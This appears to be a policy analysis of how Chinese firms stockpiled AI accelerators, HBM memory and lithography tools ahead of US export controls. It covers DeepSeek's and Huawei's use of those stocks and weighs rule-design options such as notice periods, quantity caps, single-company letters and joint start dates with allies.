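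In statements reported by Yicai Global, the three companies discuss suppliers but not reserves of dies or memory. Investors seem to have been sceptical, as shares in Biren and Iluvatar CoreX fell to their lowest prices since listing before recovering slightly. An industry analyst told Yicai that even companies with enough orders might have to reconsider how much manufacturing capacity they could get, and when.

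### What DeepSeek trained on restricted chips

DeepSeek gives the clearest example of what a company can do with chips it can no longer buy. It released its V3 model in December 2024, 14 months after the United States blocked sales of the H800 to China. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and used 2.788 million GPU-hours, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one ran:

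2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

DeepSeek could have repeated V3's official 57-day training about six times a year on the same chips. Those 57 days exclude earlier research and failed experiments, so DeepSeek needed more computing power to develop the model than the official training used.

In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek reported that building R1 on top of V3 took 512 H800s and about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of V3's total. It also disclosed that it had used A100s for early experiments with smaller models, so those chips were still useful more than two years after the ban on them.

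DeepSeek tried Huawei's chips for its next generation of models. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that this had delayed training and that DeepSeek could not get acceptable performance from the chips. They also thought DeepSeek was deliberately serving R1 slowly to save computing power. A few thousand H800s were enough to train a very successful model, but DeepSeek needed many more chips to serve its users and develop a successor.

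In 2026 DeepSeek released software that lets developers write programs for Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips through the same interface, according to 虎嗅网. This makes it easier to switch to Ascend when Nvidia chips are unavailable, provided that Huawei can supply enough chips.

The success of Chinese models is not always evidence that stockpiling worked. Patel and colleagues wrote that ByteDance had trained its Seed models in the United States on rented chips. Other developers combined old H800s with newer H20s, and none of them has published a full list of the chips it uses.

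### Whether the stockpiles bought decisive time

Huawei's production is the best evidence that stockpiling gained valuable time. Patel and colleagues thought that Huawei would have made far fewer Ascend chips in 2024 and 2025 without its TSMC dies, and those dies would have been useless without foreign HBM. At Huawei's 2025 production rate, the 7 million HBM stacks that Samsung reportedly shipped in the month before the ban would have lasted 10 to 14 months, depending on packaging losses.

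Huawei used the time to win customers. By September 2026, it said it had installed more than 1,000 "supernodes" based on the 910C. If each has the 384 chips of Huawei's standard design, they contain at least 384,000 910Cs and 3.1 million HBM stacks. Xu said Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in the Chinese market, based on Huawei's own data. He did not give the market shares or the method behind them, and Nvidia could barely sell there. Even so, customers who have adapted their software to Ascend chips are more likely to buy the next generation.

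It is less clear that the stockpile helped China develop its own HBM. CXMT began work on HBM3E as early as 2024, so its progress did not depend on Huawei's reserve. The reserve may even have slowed CXMT a little, because chip designers with stockpiled Samsung HBM have little reason to buy a worse Chinese product. Wang and colleagues believe that Chinese designers would still choose foreign memory over CXMT's if they could get it, including memory stockpiled before the ban.

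The 2026 shortages support the opposing view that stockpiling only delayed the problem. Chinese chip designers had no good replacement for foreign HBM when their reserves ran low. CXMT decided to start production even though it expected to throw away or rework most of its output, which suggests its customers were desperate for memory.

Model developers were also short of computing power. In July 2026, Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions to its Kimi K3 model because demand had exceeded its capacity (Shen, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, 2026). In November, people familiar with the company said it normally released a major model every six months but expected a release to take a year or more if it lost all access to overseas computing power (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

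If computing power alone determined the time between releases, Moonshot's forecast would mean that at least half of its capacity came from abroad, leaving far too little in China to maintain its usual pace. But the forecast comes from anonymous sources and describes a complete loss of access that had not yet happened.

Another developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. One source told The Business Times that the new restrictions could delay it until 2027. But the source also blamed US companies' efforts to stop distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one), a problem that more chips would not have solved. In November, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said performed as well as models several times its size.

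The accelerator stockpiles lasted long enough to develop at least one important model, and the chips are still useful. The memory stockpiles let Huawei keep producing for about two years, but Chinese manufacturers were not ready to take over supply. Whether those two years were decisive depends largely on how quickly CXMT can improve.

If CXMT reaches 30,000 HBM wafers a month and 25% of its output is usable, it will make about 6.8 million stacks a year. At eight stacks per chip and the same packaging losses, that is enough for around 590,000 accelerators, fewer than Patel and colleagues expected Huawei alone to ship in 2025. If CXMT raised the usable share to 50%, the same wafers would produce 13.5 million stacks a year, slightly more than China's estimated stockpile.

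## Notice periods, leaks and other choices in rule design

Critics of US export controls often blame stockpiling on the gap between a rule's announcement and the day sellers must obey it. AI Frontiers, which makes this case most clearly, calls the month before the memory control of December 2024 an "implementation gap" and recommends giving as little notice as possible of future controls. The criticism fits the memory case well but doesn't explain most of the others, because Chinese companies had ordered most of their A800s and H20s before the restrictions on them existed.

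### The cases compared

The quantities in this table are shipments unless marked otherwise, and several are rough estimates.

| Restriction | Informal warning | Formal notice | Quantity bought | Part bought during formal notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei-designed chips, 2020 | About 12 months | 120 days | About 16 billion yuan of extra materials by the end of 2019 (inventory) | Unknown, and only chips already in production |
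| A100, 2022 | None known | None | Unknown | None |
| Dutch lithography machines, 2023 | About 5 months | 63 days | €6.4 billion of ASML systems in 2023, including unrestricted ones | At most €2.4 billion |
| A800 and H800, 2023 | At least 112 days | 31 days planned, 6 for Nvidia | $6–7 billion in nine months | About 4% |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM), 2024 | About 9 months | 29 days | 13 million stacks | 7 million stacks |
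| H20, 2025 | At least 68 days | None | $4.6 billion in the last ten weeks; $16–18 billion of orders | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Unclear | 122 days | Unknown | Unknown |
| Remote access, 2026 | About 10 months | 3 days, 90 for existing services | Unknown | Unknown |

The length of the informal warning depends on which signal is counted as the first. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes growing interest in remote access in Congress in January 2026. By 31 August the warning was more specific. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the Commerce Department was working on controls, with Thailand and Singapore as likely targets. That was 77 days before the filing, so Chinese companies that began looking for overseas capacity in November had ignored or missed a fairly clear signal.

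In the table, longer formal notice is not associated with larger purchases. H20 buyers had no notice and still placed $16 billion to $18 billion of orders. The A800 had almost the same planned notice period as HBM, but only about $250 million of restricted products arrived in the six days before the government cut the period short.

A notice period helps a buyer only if the seller can deliver within it. H20s and lithography machines usually took at least six months to arrive, so their buyers could only speed up deliveries of finished or nearly finished goods. Samsung apparently had millions of stacks of older HBM at that stage, which explains why 29 days' notice mattered so much more for HBM than for other products.

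Even for HBM, the effect of the notice period is uncertain, because Patel and colleagues may have counted a whole quarter's shipments. If Samsung shipped the 7 million stacks evenly from October to December, the number shipped after the announcement was:

7,000,000 × 29 ÷ 92 ≈ 2.2 million

On these figures, an immediate ban would have stopped between 2.2 million and 7 million stacks, enough for 275,000 to 875,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs before packaging losses. It might have stopped fewer, since buyers who expected it would have tried to take delivery sooner.

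Slow rule-making allowed far more deliveries of the A800 and H800 than the grace period did. About 59% of the nine-month total, or $3.4 billion to $4.3 billion, arrived between the press leak in June 2023 and the announcement in October, roughly fifteen times the amount that arrived during the six days of notice. Many customers had ordered these chips before the leak, but a ban in June would still have stopped the deliveries.

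The threat of a restriction can also cause stockpiling, even if the restriction is never imposed. China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, expected the US government to put it on the Entity List in 2024 and bought years' worth of tools, according to Patel and colleagues, but the government did not list it.

Suspending a rule has a similar effect. In September 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies. That November, it suspended the change for a year as part of trade talks with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. The affected subsidiaries have therefore had 14 months, much longer than any grace period in the table, to buy goods that they may soon need a licence for.

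### Why the government gives notice

Most of the informal warning comes from negotiations. In the podcast discussion edited by Welch and Schneider, Greg Allen of CSIS says these involve several US departments and agencies, American industry, and foreign governments, particularly those of Japan and the Netherlands. The negotiations produced more than 200 pages of rules in December 2024. Allen says this process allows about one update a year, while Chinese customers and their suppliers look for loopholes continuously.

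The formal notice period matters more for compliance. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised its October 2022 rule a year later, it summarised industry's complaints. One commenter said the rule affected tens of millions of items, including components, software and technologies, each of which needed analysis or other handling. Another warned that companies unsure of the rule would stop legal trade to be safe. A third said BIS itself had not seemed ready to explain the rule shortly after publishing it. BIS denied that the rule was too complex for most companies but agreed that longer delays before a rule takes effect help them comply.

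Sellers may also have goods they cannot sell to anyone else. On the day of the announcement, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis gave this explanation for the HBM notice period. He said Nvidia could redirect its banned AI chips to other customers because chips were scarce, but Nvidia, Google and Amazon no longer wanted HBM2E. An immediate ban would have left Samsung with the memory. Patel's explanation is more convincing than BIS's stated reason, since Samsung needed little time to classify its memory.

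On the same podcast, Jordan Schneider predicted that planes full of HBM would fly to China over the holidays. Since an outside commentator could see this within hours, BIS had probably foreseen the shipments too and accepted them to give Samsung time.

Existing contracts are another reason for delay. A seller that stops deliveries overnight may owe its customers refunds or compensation and may already have paid its own suppliers. But a grace period that protects every existing contract also protects the large orders that customers placed because they expected a ban.

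Regulators can take public comment without delaying a rule. BIS revised its October 2022 rule partly in response to comments it received on 78 topics after the rule took effect.

### Legal authority to act at once

Most US agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, and then usually wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. These requirements generally do not apply to export controls made under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the section of that law titled *Administrative procedure* (U.S. Code, 2024). BIS cited this exemption in November 2026 when it extended the suspension of its subsidiaries rule, and stated that the exemption covered notice, public participation and delay in the effective date.

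BIS could therefore have made its October 2023 and December 2024 controls binding at once, but it chose to delay them by about a month. The section does require the president to tell two congressional committees about any proposed change in advance, but sets no minimum number of days. The president could presumably notify them the day before, although every extra person who knows about a rule can leak it.

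Some companies asked BIS to return to publishing proposed rules before final ones. BIS replied that it had mainly done so during an earlier reform, when it was taking over the regulation of goods that the State Department already controlled. Buyers could not rush to purchase those goods without a licence, so publishing the plans carried little risk. A proposal to restrict goods that are still freely available would give buyers months of official warning.

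The same law exempts export controls from the usual provisions for court review of agency decisions. Companies that object to a sudden rule therefore have fewer ways to challenge it in court, and comments may be their main chance to correct a mistake. Issuing a rule quickly thus harms them more than it would under ordinary administrative law.

### Immediate effect and single-company letters

BIS can set different compliance dates for different parts of a rule. In December 2024, it applied its provisions on software keys immediately and delayed the controls on HBM and many chipmaking tools until 31 December. It could have applied the HBM control immediately too and given only toolmakers the extra month, since their part of the rule was more complicated.

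BIS could also have protected particular companies without delaying the rule for everyone. The December rule contained a temporary general licence, valid for HBM until the end of 2026. It lets companies headquartered outside China assemble and test certain products there when the final users are elsewhere. A licence like this prevents damage to foreign companies' supply chains but does not help Huawei stockpile memory.

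Putting export restrictions into effect immediately would make stockpiling riskier as well as earlier. If a company knows it will have 29 days' notice and the seller has stock, it can wait until a ban is certain before buying. Without notice, it must either buy on a rumour and risk being left with an expensive reserve it doesn't need, or wait and risk missing its chance.

The cost of a sudden rule falls mainly on sellers. It can be large when a product has no other market, as with Nvidia's $4.5 billion charge for the H20. Sudden rules also make companies more cautious than the law requires, as when Nvidia stopped server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries in November 2026. This caution may please officials who want strict controls, but it harms customers the rule was not meant to affect.

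An is-informed letter to one company takes effect even faster than a rule. The October 2023 letter to Nvidia brought the cutoff for its main data-centre chips forward by 25 days, from 17 November to 23 October. Nvidia had been selling about $32 million to $40 million of restricted products a day in the previous quarter. At that rate, the letter stopped $0.8 billion to $1 billion of deliveries. The actual amount may have been much higher, because Nvidia was trying to speed up shipments.

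Letters work best when one or a few companies control the supply, as Samsung largely did for China's HBM in 2024. BIS probably needed a published rule to bring South Korean memory under US control, but it might then have used a letter to end Samsung's grace period early, as it had done with Nvidia.

Because a letter binds only its recipient, competitors and resellers may be able to keep selling. The government usually does not publish it, so banks, customers and allied governments may have to rely on whatever the recipient discloses. A letter can also give the rest of the industry early notice of a broader rule, as the A100 letter did.

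BIS can tighten enforcement without giving buyers a new deadline to beat, but only where an existing rule already prohibits the sale. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters of the existing licence requirement for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The reminder did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had.

### Savings clauses and quantity caps

A savings clause limited to goods en route is much narrower than a notice period. Before the announcement in December 2024, Samsung was shipping roughly 400,000 HBM stacks a month to China. If a shipment took three days, about 40,000 stacks would have been on the way at any time:

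400,000 ÷ 30 × 3 = 40,000

Even if BIS had exempted all of these, China would have received less than 1% of the 7 million stacks it reportedly obtained during the notice period. Samsung could have increased the number by loading planes as soon as it heard rumours of the rule, but it could not have kept shipping for another month. Customers who have paid for goods still in a factory or warehouse fare worse under the clause. Sellers also need to keep good records, because a shipment's legality depends on the date it left.

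Services need a different kind of exemption because rented chips are never shipped to the user. The remote-access rule gives existing customers 90 days to move their work or finish training a model. Because new services do not qualify, the exemption gives companies little incentive to sign new contracts.

A temporary quantity cap would let ordinary trade continue during a notice period without allowing a surge. For example, BIS could have capped Samsung's HBM sales to China in December 2024 at its monthly average for the previous eleven months. Samsung would then have sold 400,000 stacks that month instead of 7 million.

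BIS set a permanent cap when it opened a route for H200 sales in January 2026. The Federal Register rule limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States, so the cap can rise as US sales grow. IFP (2026), the think tank that had opposed H20 exports, estimated that the rule could allow up to one million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make that year. A high cap therefore does little to limit stockpiling.

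A cap based on past purchases would give the largest allowances to companies that bought heavily at the first rumour, and if buyers expected BIS to use caps regularly, they would have another reason to buy early. BIS could base the cap on purchases made before the first leak, but that would penalise new or fast-growing companies. It would also need reliable sales records from every supplier and staff to check them. CSIS notes that BIS has only a few hundred employees to oversee trillions of dollars of exports.

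### Joint start dates with allies

The gap between when one country imposes controls and when its allies do can last much longer than a notice period. Patel and colleagues write that Japan and the Netherlands often match US tool controls about six months late, or never. In the meantime, Japanese suppliers can charge Chinese customers extra for fast delivery.

If all three countries started their controls on the same day, they would close the gap between their start dates but not necessarily prevent stockpiling. If the US government had waited for Japan and the Netherlands in October 2022, Chinese companies could also have bought restricted American tools for another nine to eleven months. A joint date helps only if the allies can agree early and keep their plans quiet, which is difficult when the talks involve several governments and their largest toolmakers.

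Another approach is to apply US controls to allied companies from the first day, then exempt each country when it adopts matching rules. Schneider argues that the United States already has the legal power to do this through its foreign direct product rules, and that toolmakers could not easily remove American technology from their products. BIS did part of this in December 2024, when it exempted tools shipped from Japan and the Netherlands but not from South Korea. Officials told CSIS that the prospect of an exemption gave South Korea an incentive to join the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

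AI Frontiers argues that moving quickly is worth the possible loss of some allied support for the United States. That loss could be large. Tokyo Electron relied on China for 45% of its revenue, and according to AI Frontiers, Japanese lobbying helped keep CXMT off the Entity List. A government that loses trade on this scale without being consulted may put less effort into enforcement, for which the United States needs its help. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands have no matching controls on re-exports, so restricted tools can reach China through a third country.

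The remote-access rule relies more on threats. BIS wrote that it might impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, or lower their status in the US export control system. These threats can take effect faster than negotiations, and they give a government a reason to police its own data centres. But they give it little reason to warn the United States about a problem it could be punished for.

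### Thresholds that leave less room

The A800 and H800 existed because the 2022 thresholds exempted chips with slower connections, and the H20 existed because the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory. CSIS says that BIS reduced the limit on total processing performance (TPP) from 4,800 to 1,600. The lower limit applied only to chips with enough computing power per square millimetre, so the H20 was still allowed even though its TPP was 2,368.

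Chinese buyers obtained far more through these gaps than during any notice period. Nvidia sold China about $23 billion of chips this way: roughly $6 billion to $7 billion of restricted products, mainly A800s and H800s, in the nine months before the 2023 ban, then more than $12 billion of H20s in 2024 and $4.6 billion early in 2025. China bought somewhat more than $1 billion of HBM during the HBM notice period, and about $250 million of products were delivered during the A800's six days. Most of the $23 billion was spent on chips that companies wanted to use immediately, but the purchases also gave them large installed reserves when each ban arrived.

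BIS could make its limits harder to design around by setting them well below the performance of the best chips on several measures at once, including memory bandwidth. Its HBM threshold was low enough to cover every stack in production, so Samsung had no slightly weaker version ready to sell without a license. For accelerators, BIS could also require chipmakers to notify it before selling any new China-specific chip, so that it could stop a chip like the A800 before companies had bought 100,000 of them.

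The lower the limit, the more ordinary products it covers, such as gaming cards, and the more sales American companies lose. According to CSIS, the US government allowed sales of less advanced products partly to limit that loss. It therefore left some of the room below the thresholds deliberately. If officials want Nvidia to keep selling weaker chips in China, they have to accept that companies there will buy many of them whenever they fear the limit will fall.

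### The case that stockpiling does limited harm

Some stockpiling may be an acceptable downside of careful rule-making. A reserve is a one-time gain, and its share of the world's computing power shrinks as other countries add chips. Buyers also pay for the reserve, and Huawei's 2019 inventory write-down shows that even a well-planned one can include parts its owner cannot use.

Patel and colleagues believed that export controls had seriously limited China's AI industry despite the stockpiles. In September 2025 they wrote that without the controls, China would have had enough computing power for DeepSeek to have already released its next major models. They still wanted stricter enforcement, because the HBM reserve had helped Huawei keep producing AI chips.

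Another argument against acting too quickly is that sales to Chinese customers help American and allied companies pay for research and new factories. This was a weak reason to let Nvidia keep selling A800s in 2023, when it had too few chips for its customers and could sell its output elsewhere. The argument was stronger for Samsung's old HBM and Nvidia's unsold H20s, which had few or no other buyers. Even then, regulators have to weigh the seller's gain against what the product lets the buyer do. The last-minute HBM sales were worth about 6% of Samsung's memory revenue for one quarter, but on SemiAnalysis's figures they supplied the memory for more than half a million working accelerators.

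Supporters of chip sales also argue that each American chip reduces demand for Chinese ones. According to AI Frontiers, part of the reasoning behind the H200 decision was that companies that can buy Nvidia's chips will not want worse ones from Huawei. If so, a rush to buy H20s takes customers from Huawei just when it needs them to fund better products and write software for its chips.

This argument applies only to finished accelerators. Stockpiled HBM went into Huawei's own chips, and stockpiled lithography machines help Chinese factories make more of them, so both strengthen Nvidia's competitors in China.

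Even for accelerators, American chips can replace only as many Chinese ones as China would otherwise have made. IFP estimates that a million H200s would provide four times as much computing power as the chips China makes in a year. If these imports replaced all Chinese production, China would still have four times the new computing power it would have had without them. But Huawei could not meet demand in 2026, so most imported chips would have added to Chinese ones instead of replacing them.

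If a ban begins before the original delivery date, front-loading gives the buyer chips it would otherwise never have received. If trade continues, as it usually does after a tariff, the buyer only gets the same chips earlier. For example, a company that moves a delivery from June to March gains several years' use of the chips if a ban begins in April, compared with three months' use if there is no ban.
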